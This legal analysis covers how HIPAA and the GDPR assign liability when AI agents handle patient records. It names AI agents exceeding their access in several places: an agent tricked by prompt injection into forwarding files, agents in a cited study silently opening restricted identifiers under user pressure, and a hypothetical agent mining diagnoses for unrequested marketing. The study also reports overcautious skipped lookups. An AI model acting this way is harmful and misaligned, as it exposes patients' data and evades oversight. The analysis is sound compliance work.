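A vendor's lawyer would argue that the vendor is the clinic's legal agent, because HHS's test is whether the customer can direct the performance of the service after the relationship begins, and the clinic does so hundreds of times a day. The clinic would answer that using a product is different from directing the company that made it. Typing a search into a hosted database does not make the database company the user's legal agent, and if it did, nearly every software supplier would be an agent of its customers.

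Whether the clinic controls the vendor may depend largely on what the vendor has agreed to provide. A clinic that can tell the human operators at an outside answering service which calls to put through is directing the service's performance. A vendor that replaces the operators with an AI agent and still promises to "handle your appointments" has sold much the same service, and it would be odd if the change of technology ended the clinic's control. A vendor that sells access to a configurable tool has promised less, and the clinic's instructions look more like ordinary use of the tool. HHS wrote its guidance with human contractors in mind, so neither conclusion is certain.

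A provider's expertise also affects whether a company it hires is its legal agent. HHS says that a company hired to remove identifying details from a small provider's records is probably not the provider's legal agent, because the provider lacks the expertise to instruct it. Similarly, a clinic may know which patients its AI agent should call but not how to make it ignore hidden text in an email. If the AI agent's security fails, this lack of expertise helps the clinic argue that the vendor was not its legal agent. That argument may not be enough, since HHS also says that a legal agency can exist without a right to control every aspect of the work.

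#### Whether a leak falls within the scope of the agency

Even if the vendor is the clinic's legal agent, the clinic is liable only for conduct within the scope of the agency. HHS interprets that scope broadly, generally including anything done in the course of the assigned work, even if the business associate was careless, made a mistake or ignored a specific instruction. HHS gives the example of a business associate that sends a health plan more information than the plan needs to pay a claim, contrary to the covered entity's clear instructions. A vendor's AI scheduling agent emailing the wrong patient would fall more clearly within the scope.

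Conduct is generally outside the scope of agency if it is solely for the benefit of the business associate or a third party. This exception fits poorly when a prompt injection makes the AI agent forward the file, although a clinic could argue that only the attacker gained. The vendor, rather than its software, is the possible legal agent. It was trying to schedule appointments for the clinic, though with inadequate security, and did not intend to help the attacker. The exception fits better if a vendor secretly copies patient files to build its own product, in breach of its agreement.

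Under the control test, a clinic that demands the right to direct how the vendor runs the agent may prevent some leaks, but it also takes on more liability for those that still occur. The clinic can avoid part of this dilemma by limiting what the agent can access in the clinic's own systems. A login that opens only the appointment book, for example, restricts the agent without giving the clinic any new authority over the vendor.

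### Five hard cases

Some model developers offer business customers a service in which the developer processes each prompt and keeps nothing afterwards. A developer that handles PHI this way for a covered entity or business associate is still a business associate itself, unless it qualifies as a conduit. The definition of a business associate includes anyone who *receives* PHI on behalf of either one, and the developer must receive the text before its model can respond. Keeping nothing does reduce what a later break-in could expose.

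HHS's *FAQ 2077* limits the *conduit exception* to services that only transmit PHI, including any temporary storage that the transmission involves. HHS's examples are the postal service, couriers and internet service providers, which may see PHI occasionally but have no need to read it.

The conduit exception almost certainly does not apply to the developer, because HHS said that a company that requires access to PHI to perform its service is not a conduit. A language model has to process the diagnosis to summarise it, and it sends back new text instead of delivering the original. The developer's best counterargument is that its access is as brief as an internet provider's, since HHS also described the difference between carriers and storage companies as one between transient and persistent access.

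The conduit exception may apply to other companies the agent uses. When the scheduling agent texts a patient, the phone network that carries the message is a conduit. But a messaging platform that keeps a searchable history of the clinic's texts maintains PHI, so it needs a business associate agreement.

Under HHS's cloud guidance, a cloud company that stores only encrypted PHI and does not have the key is still a business associate. HHS reasons that encryption keeps people from reading the data but does not stop someone from corrupting it or making it unavailable.

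The parties can divide the security work. For example, the clinic might control who logs in while the host protects its own administrative tools. The host is not responsible for failures that are solely the clinic's. If the clinic gives an AI agent a valid login to every record and the agent leaks them, the host will have a good defence. Vendors and model developers are rarely in the host's position, because current language models ordinarily need readable text.

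Suppose the agent, while arranging an appointment for a patient who speaks Portuguese, sends the clinic's notes to an online translation service. Nobody at the clinic or the vendor chose the service, and neither organization has an agreement with it. Whichever one runs the agent has disclosed PHI without the required agreement. Its ignorance is unlikely to excuse it, because it could have restricted the agent to approved tools.

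The translation company may also have become a business associate without knowing it, because it received PHI to do part of the vendor's job and HHS says that a subcontractor can have that status without a contract. The company could reply that no *person* delegated anything to it, because a program made the choice. That reply works only if the agent's choice is not the vendor's own, which is hard to defend if the agent is merely the vendor's instrument. The 30-day defence is safer, since it gives the company time to return or destroy the notes once it discovers them, or should have discovered them.

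A similar problem arises when a doctor manually pastes a patient's history into a personal chatbot account. The doctor belongs to the clinic's workforce, so section 160.402(c) can make the clinic liable. The conduct was part of the job if the doctor wanted help drafting a referral letter, even if the clinic's policy forbade it, but probably not if the doctor acted from a purely personal motive, as Skelton did in *Morrison*.

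The chatbot company's position is less clear. Its contract is with the doctor as a private customer, so it can argue that it was not acting on behalf of any clinic. But the doctor was using the chatbot to do the clinic's work. Morgan Lewis advises keeping PHI out of publicly available AI tools. A clinic that forbids these tools without giving doctors an approved alternative should expect some doctors to use them anyway.

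### The Serviceaide exposure

Serviceaide, a Californian company that sells agentic AI, provided IT support management to Catholic Health, a hospital system based in Buffalo, New York. In 2025 Serviceaide disclosed that patient data had been exposed. Becker's Hospital Review's *Agentic AI data breach exposes 483,000 New York health system patients* put the number of patients affected at 483,126.

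The cause of the Catholic Health exposure appears to have been an ordinary misconfiguration rather than an AI agent's decision. Serviceaide's *Notice of Security Incident* (2025) says that information in a Catholic Health database was "inadvertently made publicly available" and mentions no action by an agent. The database was public from September 19 to November 5, 2024. The information varied by patient and could include names, Social Security numbers, dates of birth, diagnoses and treatment, insurance details, and email addresses or usernames with passwords. Serviceaide found no evidence that anyone had copied the data but could not rule it out.

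Serviceaide learned of the exposure on November 15, 2024. It hired another company to work out whose data was involved, received the results on March 20, 2025, and sent patients letters dated May 9, almost six months after the discovery. The letters came from Serviceaide, not Catholic Health, and offered free credit monitoring. Serviceaide also reported the incident to HHS on May 9 as unauthorised access or disclosure, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

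Law firms began looking for clients within days. A former patient sued Serviceaide in federal court in California on May 18, according to *AI company sued over breach affecting New York health system patients* in Becker's Hospital Review. HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, so such a claim must rest on other law.

Serviceaide was a business associate because it maintained PHI for a hospital system, Catholic Health, regardless of the type of software it sold. Whether Catholic Health could also be penalized for Serviceaide's mistake would depend on how much control it had over Serviceaide's work. The case shows that the database behind a vendor's agent matters as well as what the agent does, because the database can expose every patient at once, while the agent may send one file to the wrong address.

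### Settlements over agreements and against business associates

The HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) usually resolves these cases by settlement. The company pays and promises to correct its practices, but does not admit liability. *HIPAA and the cloud*, published in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that Oregon Health & Science University agreed in July 2016 to pay $2.7 million after its staff stored patient information on a Google-based cloud platform without a business associate agreement. The cloud server held data on more than 3,000 people. The investigation also covered other security failures, so the payment was not only for the missing agreement.

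OCR reached two similar settlements earlier that year. North Memorial Health Care in Minnesota paid $1.55 million in a case involving a missing agreement with a contractor and an inadequate assessment of security risks. Raleigh Orthopaedic Clinic in North Carolina paid $750,000 after giving the X-ray films and related information of 17,300 patients to a company without an agreement. The Raleigh case most closely resembles an agent giving PHI to an unapproved tool, because the clinic handed over the data before any contract restricted what the company could do with it.

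OCR has also pursued business associates themselves. In June 2016, Catholic Health Care Services of the Archdiocese of Philadelphia, which managed nursing homes, paid $650,000 after the theft of an unencrypted phone containing data on 412 residents. In 2023, the software company MedEvolve paid $350,000 after leaving a server with the PHI of 230,572 people open to the internet. OCR also alleged that MedEvolve had not assessed its security risks properly and had no agreement with one of its subcontractors.

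None of these cases involved an AI agent, but the facts of MedEvolve's case are close to Serviceaide's. MedEvolve paid about $1.50 for each person whose data it exposed.

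## Permitted use, over-access and penalties under HIPAA

When an AI agent handles PHI, whether the clinic or a vendor that is a business associate breaks HIPAA depends on why the agent read or sent the data and how much it read or sent.

### What an AI agent may read and send

According to Groom Law Group's *Reproductive Health Care New HIPAA Restrictions Compliance Checklist* (2024), a covered entity or business associate needs the patient's authorisation to use or disclose PHI unless the purpose is treatment, payment or health care operations, or another express exception applies. Moving an appointment falls within these purposes, and HHS counts even appointment reminders as part of treatment. Emailing the file to a stranger serves none of them, so it would be unlawful even if the agent attached only one page.

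The agent opened the diagnoses and prescriptions in order to move the visit, so the purpose test doesn't rule out the over-access. The amount it read comes under the *minimum necessary* standard in section 164.502(b) of the HIPAA rules, which requires reasonable efforts to limit PHI to the minimum needed for the purpose. Under section 164.514(d), a clinic must identify which members of its workforce need which kinds of PHI and make reasonable efforts to limit their access accordingly. It also may not use, disclose or request an entire medical record unless it can specifically justify needing all of it, and rescheduling a visit is unlikely to justify that.

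HIPAA's minimum necessary standard exempts disclosures to a health care provider for treatment, and requests by one, so a hospital can send a specialist a whole file without weighing each page. The exemption doesn't mention *uses*, so the standard still applies when a clinic reads its own files, even for treatment. This makes the exemption narrower than lawyers and researchers often suggest when they say that the standard exempts treatment. HHS lets hospitals give doctors, nurses and others involved in treatment access to entire records as needed, but a scheduling agent's job is closer to a receptionist's than to a nurse's.

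If the vendor runs the agent on its own servers, the clinic discloses the file to the vendor. The vendor is not a health care provider, so the exemption does not obviously apply. The vendor could argue that it requested the file on behalf of the clinic, which is a provider. That argument seems reasonable for an agent that helps a doctor choose a drug, but weaker for one that keeps a calendar.

The clinic's best defence is that the law requires only reasonable efforts to limit access. Receptionists can often open more of the record than they need because the software lacks finer access controls, and an agent using a receptionist's login gets the same access. But a clinic that could easily have given the agent a narrower login will have trouble arguing that the wider one was reasonable.

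The Privacy Rule amendments of November 2026 are unlikely to change this analysis. They take effect on January 19, 2027 (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*), and covered entities then have another 180 days to comply (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). At its April meeting, NCVHS (2026), a committee that advises HHS on health data, described a new exception to the minimum necessary standard in the proposed version. The exception covered disclosures to health plans for coordinating an individual patient's care, so it could matter to an insurer's care-management agent but not to a clinic's scheduling agent.

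### How often agents open data they do not need

Lee and colleagues tested over-access in 374,000 trials on 100 synthetic records, with marker strings in place of patients' identifiers. Each agent had one tool that returned identifiers, and its description warned that it was restricted. Two other tools returned clinical information and laboratory results with the identifiers removed. Five of the tasks, such as checking for drug interactions or staging kidney disease, needed only these two tools. Another four, such as looking up an insurance number, needed identifiers.

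The researchers also varied the agent's standing instructions. One version did not mention privacy, the next included a sentence telling the agent to open identifiers only when strictly necessary, and the strictest was a formal policy modelled on HIPAA's standard. A separate worst-case setting told the agent to gather everything it could. The user's request had one plain version and six that added pressure, for example by claiming an emergency, telling the agent to ignore privacy rules, or asserting without evidence that someone had approved every lookup.

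In each trial, the model first chose which tools to call and then wrote an answer from what they returned, so the researchers could compare what it had opened with what it revealed. They called a lookup *silent* if no marker appeared in the answer. These are the rates for the tasks that needed no identifiers, leaving out the worst-case setting:

| Model | Opened identifiers | Opened them silently |
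|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |

Most of this happened when the user applied pressure. When the user made a plain request, the three weaker performers opened identifiers in about 1% of trials, and never silently once the instructions mentioned privacy. When the user claimed that someone had approved every lookup, the same three opened identifiers in 43–76% of trials. The formal policy cut the overall rate to 1.3–6.7%, depending on the model, but about half to nine-tenths of the remaining lookups were silent. A receptionist making ordinary requests under a clear policy would therefore rarely trigger this behaviour, but an impatient or dishonest one might trigger it often.

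The extra data did not clearly improve the answers. In 8–30% of unnecessary lookups, depending on the model, the model wrote in its reasoning that the tool would open protected data and then called it anyway, although the two AI raters that checked these labels agreed on this category only about half the time.

A check before each lookup worked much better than instructions alone. Lee and colleagues took 1,356 unnecessary lookups that DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed under the formal policy and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to approve or refuse each one. It refused all of them, and wrongly refused only 0.6% of a separate set of necessary lookups. The check would probably perform worse in real clinics, because the researchers gave the checking model the same criterion they had used to label the tasks. Agents can also be too cautious. When Claude Opus 4.8 was the agent and its instructions contained the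 one-sentence warning, it skipped 15.4% of the lookups it needed.

The study has other limits. Real clinical notes mix names with medical details, so a clinic can't always separate the two as neatly as the researchers did. The researchers, not clinicians, decided which tasks needed identifiers. They ran the two best performers only once, with different reasoning settings, and did not test prompt injection. The study also differs from the clinic's case because its agents needed the diagnosis but not the patient's name, while a scheduling agent needs the name but not the diagnosis.

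Lee and colleagues call their test stricter than HIPAA, which mainly bases access on people's roles and does not review every request, and they do not claim that each unnecessary lookup broke the law. But the silent lookups also make HIPAA hard to enforce, because regulators usually learn about violations from complaints and breach reports. A patient may complain after hearing about a test result from a stranger, but would see no sign that an agent had read their file for no reason. HIPAA's right to an accounting doesn't help either, since it covers certain disclosures but not internal uses.

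OCR can penalise over-access when it finds out about it. In 2023, Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State paid $240,000 after 23 security guards used their logins to view the records of 419 people without a job-related reason. A case involving an AI scheduling agent would be harder, because the agent has a reason to open every file it touches, while guards have little reason to open medical records at all. An investigator would have to compare what the agent read with what each task required. Lee and colleagues recommend that access logs record the task and purpose behind each lookup, which would make that comparison possible.

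### Does a tricked AI agent "disclose" anything?

The main judicial limit on HIPAA penalties is *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. HHS*, which the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court decided in January 2021. In 2012 someone stole a laptop from a faculty member of the Houston hospital, and a trainee lost a USB drive. The next year a visiting researcher lost another drive. None of the devices was encrypted, and together they held data on almost 35,000 people. HHS fined the hospital $4,348,000 for failing to encrypt the data and for disclosing it without permission. After the hospital went to court, HHS conceded that it could not defend a fine of more than $450,000. The court vacated the whole penalty as arbitrary and unlawful.

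The court noted that the rule requires "a mechanism" to encrypt data. The hospital had one, and the rule did not require it to protect every device. HHS had also chosen not to penalise other organisations for similar losses, without explaining why it treated the hospital differently, and had misread the annual limits on penalties.

The part of the ruling that matters most for AI agents is about disclosure, which HIPAA's rules define as the release, transfer, provision of access to, or divulging of information outside the organisation that holds it. The court read those words as describing an affirmative act, so a hospital does not disclose data when a thief takes it. It also held that HHS must show that someone outside the organisation received the information.

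An agent that emails one patient's results to another patient probably meets this reading, because the clinic's own system sent the message and an outsider received it. The clinic could object that there was no affirmative act because no person there chose to send the file. But if the agent is the clinic's instrument, the clinic acted through it, much as it would through a mail-merge program that sent letters to the wrong addresses. The court was distinguishing acts from losses, and a sent email is hard to describe as a loss.

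Prompt injection is harder to classify as a disclosure. The clinic would say that the attacker used the agent to steal the file. If a hacker takes over a hospital's mail server and makes it send out patient records, the server has technically transferred them, but most people would call that theft by the hacker rather than a disclosure by the hospital.

HHS would compare the agent to the tricked receptionist, who is deceived but still divulges the information. This comparison seems closer, because the attacker never gained control of the clinic's system and only sent a message, to which the agent responded using access the clinic had given it. But a receptionist, unlike software, is a person who can perform an affirmative act. A court that took the word "instrument" literally might ask who held the instrument at the time, and it could find that the attacker did.

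Over-access inside the clinic is a use, so it does not need to meet the definition of disclosure. The Fifth Circuit's decision would make it harder to penalise an exposure like Serviceaide's as a disclosure, because Serviceaide found no evidence that anyone had copied the data. But that court covers only Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and courts elsewhere may read the definition more broadly.

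### Security Rule duties that apply to AI agents

HHS can penalise poor security without proving a disclosure. The Security Rule imposes separate duties on covered entities and business associates, and several of these duties fit AI agents well even though HHS issued the rule in 2003.

The *access control* standard, for example, requires an organisation to allow access only to "persons or software programs" that have been granted access rights. An AI agent is clearly a software program, even though it can't belong to the workforce, so a clinic has to decide what the agent may open, just as it does for a new employee. The rule also requires a unique name or number for tracking each user. If the agent uses a receptionist's login, the clinic may be unable to tell afterwards which of them opened a file.

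*Risk analysis* means an accurate and thorough assessment of the risks to electronic PHI. A clinic that assessed its systems in 2023 and connected an agent to them in 2026 probably needs to reassess them, because the agent can send out data that previously stayed in those systems. The new assessment should cover prompt injection and everything the agent can reach. The clinic must then reduce the risks it finds to a reasonable level.

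*Audit controls* record and examine activity in systems that hold PHI, and a related duty requires regular review of the records. These rules are the most likely to reveal unnoticed access. But a busy agent may create thousands of entries a day, more than any clinic manager will read, and the rule does not specify how much review is enough. The *integrity* standard requires protection against improper alteration or destruction of PHI, so it would apply to an agent that deletes an allergy note even if nothing leaked.

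A clinic could also rely on *M.D. Anderson* to argue that it had a mechanism for logging activity, even if the log missed some of what the agent did. The argument is weaker for risk analysis, because an assessment that ignores the agent is not thorough.

HHS proposed a major overhaul of the Security Rule in January 2025. The proposal would end most of organisations' current freedom to decide whether certain measures, including encryption, are reasonable for them. It would also require them to keep a regularly updated inventory of technology that can affect electronic PHI. In explaining the proposal, HHS discussed including AI tools in that inventory.

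HHS has neither finalised nor withdrawn the Security Rule overhaul. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) notes that the government's regulatory agenda now lists it as a "long-term action". The final rule was previously projected for May 2026 and is now projected for July 2027. HHS received nearly 5,000 comments on the proposal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) notes that HHS took from July 2010 to January 2013 to finalise its last major set of HIPAA changes, even under a single president. The Security Rule proposal comes from the previous administration. Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027* says that HHS may revise some provisions before finalising them, and that the existing rule remains fully enforceable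 until then.

### What a violation costs

HHS sets civil penalties according to how culpable the organisation was. *Reasonable cause* covers an organisation that knew of the violation, or would have known with reasonable diligence, but did not act with wilful neglect. *Wilful neglect* means a conscious, intentional failure to comply or reckless indifference to the duty. The amounts below come from HHS's August 2024 inflation adjustment, so later figures are slightly higher.

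| Culpability | Penalty per violation | Annual limit for identical violations |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know, and could not reasonably have known | $141 to $71,162 | $35,581 |
| Reasonable cause | $1,424 to $71,162 | $142,355 |
| Wilful neglect, corrected within 30 days | $14,232 to $71,162 | $355,808 |
| Wilful neglect, not corrected within 30 days | $71,162 to $2,134,831 | $2,134,831 |

The annual limits come from a policy HHS adopted in 2019, after deciding it had misread the statute. The regulation still allows the highest limit at every level, and HHS could abandon the policy. For now, the limits matter more than the amounts per violation. Suppose an agent needlessly reads 5,000 patients' files in a year, the clinic could not reasonably have known, and HHS counts each patient as one violation. The minimum penalties add up to $705,000, but the limit reduces that to $35,581, about $7 a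 file. Each HIPAA provision has its own limit, so a clinic that also lacked a risk analysis could pay more.

The penalty level depends on what the organisation knew, since software can't know or neglect a legal duty. A clinic will struggle to claim the lowest level because prompt injection and excessive access are well-known problems. If managers see in the logs that the agent opens whole files and leave it running, HHS could allege wilful neglect. The clinic can also use the 30-day defence, unless its neglect was wilful. It can narrow the agent's access in an afternoon, but has no way to recall a file already emailed to a stranger.

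### OCR's recent cases

OCR has recently pursued many ransomware cases, in which criminals lock an organisation's data and demand payment. On June 18, 2026, HHS (2026) announced a settlement with the employee health plans of the retailer Spencer Gifts, its 20th enforcement action over ransomware. In August, the hospital system OSF Healthcare paid $552,250 over another ransomware attack (Jaeger, 2026, *OSF Healthcare pays $552,250 for HIPAA violations from ransomware breach*).

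A slightly older case is closer to prompt injection. In December 2023, Lafourche Medical Group in Louisiana paid $480,000 in OCR's first settlement over phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to get into someone's account. The attack exposed data on about 34,900 people. OCR found that Lafourche had never conducted a risk analysis before the attack and had no procedures for regularly reviewing activity in its systems. OCR pursued the company for these failures even though an outsider had deceived someone there. It could do the same to a clinic whose agent obeyed a malicious email, without having to decide whether the agent had "disclosed" the file.

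None of these cases concerns an AI agent's own conduct, nor does any well-known OCR case. Fisher (2026), in *Record Access Remains an Issue*, wrote in August that the pace of announced OCR settlements had "slowed significantly" over the previous year and a half. In the newest one at the time, the eye-care company Azul Vision paid $50,000 because it took about two years to give a patient a copy of their own records. The case did not involve a leak, and was the 55th settlement in OCR's campaign on patients' access to their records.

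### Suing under state law

Patients cannot sue under HIPAA, and its civil penalties ordinarily go to the government, so a patient who wants compensation has to rely mainly on state-law claims such as negligence or breach of confidence. HIPAA can still help show what a careful clinic would have done. In *Byrne v. Avery Center for Obstetrics and Gynecology* (2014), a clinic had mailed a patient's records to a court in response to a subpoena without telling the patient. The Connecticut Supreme Court held that HIPAA did not block the patient's negligence claim and could inform the standard of care.

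Employers can also be liable for what their staff look up. In *Walgreen Co. v. Hinchy* (2014), an Indiana appeals court upheld a $1.44 million award against Walgreens and one of its pharmacists. The pharmacist had looked up the prescriptions of a woman who once dated the pharmacist's husband, and told him what they showed. Walgreens was vicariously liable for the pharmacist's actions. Vicarious liability doesn't apply when an AI agent looks up the records, so a patient would have to argue that the clinic was careless in giving the agent so much access.

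Some state statutes let patients sue without proving financial loss. California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act allows $1,000 for each patient whose records a provider negligently releases. If a vendor's agent released a large hospital's records, the total could far exceed any HIPAA penalty. But in *Sutter Health v. Superior Court* (2014), a California appeals court rejected claims over a stolen computer that held data on about four million patients, because nobody alleged that an unauthorised person had looked at the data. A patient whose file the agent emailed to a stranger might be able to show that the stranger opened it. If the agent accessed more data than it should have but disclosed none of it, the patient probably has no claim under that statute, because no unauthorised person saw the file.

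## Controller and processor: who answers under the GDPR

Suppose the clinic whose scheduling agent forwarded a patient's file to a stranger is in Valencia instead of the United States. Under the GDPR, duties depend first on who decides what happens to the data, whereas under HIPAA they depend mainly on who handles it and for whom.

### Who decides and who carries out

Under Article 4 of the GDPR, a *controller* is whoever "determines the purposes and means" of processing personal data, alone or with others. A *processor* is a separate person or body that processes the data on the controller's behalf. Processing includes almost anything done with data, such as reading, storing, sending or deleting it.

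The facts determine these roles, whatever the contract says. If a vendor decides why patients' data is processed, it is a controller even if its contract calls it a processor. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, says in its guidelines on the two roles that only a controller may choose the *essential means*, such as which data to process, about whom, for how long, and who may see it. A processor can make more technical choices, such as which software to use, without becoming a controller.

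The clinic is a controller because it decided to use patients' data to manage appointments and gave an agent access for that purpose. The vendor that hosts the agent is the clinic's processor. Article 28 requires a contract between them, with terms much like those of a business associate agreement. The contract must require the vendor to process data only on the clinic's documented instructions.

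HIPAA and the GDPR treat subcontractors differently. A clinic covered by HIPAA may never learn who its vendor's subcontractors are, but under Article 28 of the GDPR a processor needs the controller's written authorisation to bring in another processor. If a clinic has given a general authorisation, the vendor must still announce changes so that the clinic can object. A vendor that wants to send prompts to a different model developer therefore has to tell the clinic first. The vendor also remains fully liable to the clinic if the developer fails in its duties.

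A model developer that receives patients' data only to answer the vendor's prompts is a processor too. If it also keeps the prompts to train its next model for its own benefit, it becomes a controller for that training. If the vendor downloads the model and runs it on its own servers, the developer has no role in processing the clinic's data.

*Joint controllers* determine the purposes and means together. For example, the clinic and the vendor might pool appointment records to build a tool that predicts missed visits, so that the clinic can use the tool and the vendor can sell it. Joint control can also arise without any agreement, as in a case involving a Lithuanian health agency.

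In 2020, Lithuania's National Public Health Centre asked a company to build an app for monitoring people exposed to Covid-19 and told it which questions the app should ask. The centre never bought the app, for lack of funding, but the company released it anyway, with a privacy policy that named both organisations as controllers. The Lithuanian authority fined the centre €12,000 and the company €3,000. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held in case C-683/21 that the centre could be a controller even though it had not handled any data or approved the release, because it had helped to decide what the app was for and how it would work. The centre would not have been a controller if it had expressly objected before the app became public.

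A hospital that helps a vendor design an agent may likewise be a controller if the vendor tries the agent on real patients, even before anyone signs a contract.

### The services an agent calls

Agents also send data to services that nobody thinks of as part of the product. The AEPD recommends classifying each of these as if a human employee had used it. Applied to the Valencia clinic, its approach gives these results:

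| What the agent does | Role of the outside service |
|---|---|
| Looks up a bus timetable without revealing who is asking | None |
| Saves notes without personal data in an account linked to one receptionist, to keep the context | Processor |
| Has a patient's message translated | Processor |
| Looks up a patient in a public register | Separate controller |
| Sends treatment costs to the patient's insurer | Separate controller |

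The translation service that the agent found for itself in the HIPAA example would therefore be a processor, and the clinic would need an Article 28 contract with it before the agent sent it anything. The clinic cannot arrange a contract in the seconds between the agent choosing a tool and using it. The practical solution is to confine the agent to a list of services the clinic has already checked, which is one of the measures the AEPD proposes.

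The AEPD also says that a controller must design and document its data flows, identify the third parties involved in each system, and record their roles. These records will go out of date because online providers often change their terms without asking, so the AEPD expects controllers to keep checking the terms. For instance, a provider might start using customers' data to retrain its models. That may be lawful, but the clinic has to find out and decide whether to keep using the service.

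An agent can also create legal relationships by accident. If it clicks "accept" on a website's terms to access a calendar, it may appear to consent to a new use of the receptionist's or patient's data. The AEPD says organisations should not let agents give such consent without some form of control.

### Does autonomy shift responsibility?

The AEPD treats agents as a means of processing chosen by the controller, so the controller has to manage the new risks, ensure that the agents comply with the GDPR and consider whether their effects on people are proportionate. A&O Shearman's *AEPD publishes guidance on Agentic Artificial Intelligence from a data protection perspective* (2026) notes that responsibilities are harder to determine when an agent acts autonomously. But that difficulty mostly comes from having more companies to classify, and the clinic is still the controller because it decided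 to use the agent.

The clinic also cannot pass its responsibility to the employee who supervises the agent. The AEPD lists this as a separate threat because organisations are tempted to blame the supervisor for faults in the design of the whole system. Supervisors should have clearly assigned and limited duties, and having them does not replace the controller's own diligence. The clinic should expect that a receptionist who approves 200 of the agent's emails a day will eventually approve one that should not be sent.

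*Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of the January 2026 report on agents by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), rejects the idea that agents are legal entities, "even if organisations using agentic AI may seek to blame it for errors". The ICO accepts that developers and deployers do not fully control what agents do, but holds that they remain responsible because they control whether to deploy an agent and how much risk to tolerate. Elsewhere in the report, it lists new risks that agents bring, including the difficulty of working out who is controller and who is processor along the supply chain.

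These documents carry different weight. The AEPD's is guidance from the authority that would investigate the Valencia clinic, but it discusses agents in general and does not bind courts or other countries' authorities. The ICO's report gives only early views and expressly does not constitute guidance, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*. It also concerns the UK's version of the GDPR, which defines controllers and processors in the same way.

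In February 2026, the Dutch data protection authority publicly warned people and organisations about the security of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and similar experimental tools. It advised against running them on systems that hold sensitive data. The warning does not settle who the controller is, but it makes it harder for a Dutch organisation to claim later that it did not know such agents were risky.

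### When an agent departs from its instructions

Suppose the clinic tells the vendor's agent to fill empty appointment slots. The agent searches the patients' diagnoses for people with diabetes and emails them an offer of paid foot checks. Nobody at the clinic or the vendor asked it to do any marketing or to use health data for it. The AEPD would call this misalignment, its term for an agent pursuing goals that differ from those of the user, the organisation or the law.

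The agent cannot be the controller, because Article 4 reserves that role for a natural or legal person, a public authority, a public agency or some "other body". It is less clear whether software can determine a purpose in a looser sense. The EDPB uses a dictionary definition of a purpose as an anticipated outcome that someone intends or that guides planned actions. The ICO expects agents to have no intentions for at least the next two to five years, but selling foot checks did guide this agent's actions. Even if that counts as a purpose, a person or organisation must still be responsible for it.

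Under Article 28(10), a processor that infringes the GDPR by determining the purposes and means of processing is treated as the controller of that processing. This clearly covers a vendor that secretly uses the clinic's records to train its own product. It probably also covers a vendor that built its agent to maximise revenue at every clinic, because the vendor chose the agent's aim.

The foot-check emails are harder to classify if the agent misread an ordinary instruction. On a literal reading of Article 28(10), the vendor did not determine the purposes or means of the processing, so it remains a processor and the clinic remains the controller of the task it set, even though the task went wrong.

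The Lithuanian case supports a broader reading. The court held there that an authority can fine a controller for what a processor does on its behalf, unless the processor:

- acted for its own purposes;
- processed the data in a way that was incompatible with the arrangements the controller had set; or
- acted in a way to which nobody could reasonably think the controller had agreed.

The court added that Article 28(10) makes the processor a controller in such a situation. A company chooses to act for its own purposes, but its software can break the controller's arrangements without anyone choosing that. If the court meant to include such failures, the vendor would be the controller of the foot-check emails. But the judges were probably thinking of companies that knowingly exceed their instructions, and the court has not yet applied the rule to an agent that malfunctions.

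On either reading, the clinic's own conduct matters. If it gave the agent every patient's diagnosis and told it to fill the slots by any method, it can hardly claim it never agreed to such use. Its position is much better if the contract limited the agent to people on the waiting list and the agent's login gave access to no other records, but then the agent could not have found the diabetic patients.

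HIPAA is stricter than the GDPR on this point, because a clinic can be liable even when a vendor that is its legal agent ignores a specific instruction. Under the GDPR, a controller can avoid a fine for its processor's conduct if the processor departs seriously enough from the controller's arrangements. A clinic that runs the AI agent on its own computers doesn't have this protection, because it has no processor.

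The trial judge found that Morrisons was not directly liable for Andrew Skelton's leak because Skelton, a rogue employee, had himself become the data controller of the copy he leaked. An AI agent can't take over that role from a company as a rogue employee can, so the role goes to the vendor or stays with the clinic.

Most failures don't raise this problem. An agent that emails the wrong patient has done the clinic's scheduling badly, but it hasn't used the data for a new purpose. With prompt injection, the new purpose is the attacker's. The attacker becomes a controller of the stolen copy but is unlikely to respond to the AEPD. The remaining question is whether the clinic and the vendor protected the data properly.

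### Fines require fault

An authority can fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent infringement. The Court of Justice established this on 5 December 2023 in both the Lithuanian case and *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21).

Deutsche Wohnen, a large German landlord, kept tenants' personal data, including financial information, in an archive that could not delete data the company no longer needed. The Berlin authority fined it more than €14 million. A Berlin court ended the case because German law required the authority to trace the infringement to a particular person in the company's management. The Court of Justice rejected that requirement. A company answers for anyone who acts in the course of its business and on its behalf, and the authority need not identify that person or show that managers knew. The authority must still show fault, but it is enough that the company could not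 have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, even if it did not realise it was breaking the GDPR.

In the Valencia clinic's case, the AEPD could therefore look at what the clinic did as an organisation, without having to find the employee who misconfigured the agent. That would include what access the clinic gave the agent and whether it tested how the agent handled hostile emails. A clinic that had limited the agent to the appointment book and required approval for outgoing emails would have a good defence if a new kind of attack succeeded.

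The clinic has a weaker defence than it might expect if it argues that it could not have predicted the agent's behaviour. The AEPD says that unpredictable behaviour is not inherent in AI agents and comes from particular systems that lack adequate control over their sources, tools and memory. This seems too optimistic about language models, which can respond differently to small changes in wording even in a well-run system. But a regulator that holds the AEPD's view will treat unpredictability as a sign that the clinic lacked control, and the clinic will need records showing that it had adequate control.

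Article 83 sets two ceilings for fines, each the higher of a fixed sum and a share of worldwide annual turnover:

| What the organisation breached | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Duties on security, processor contracts or data protection by design | €10 million or 2% |
| Basic principles, conditions for using health data, or people's rights | €20 million or 4% |

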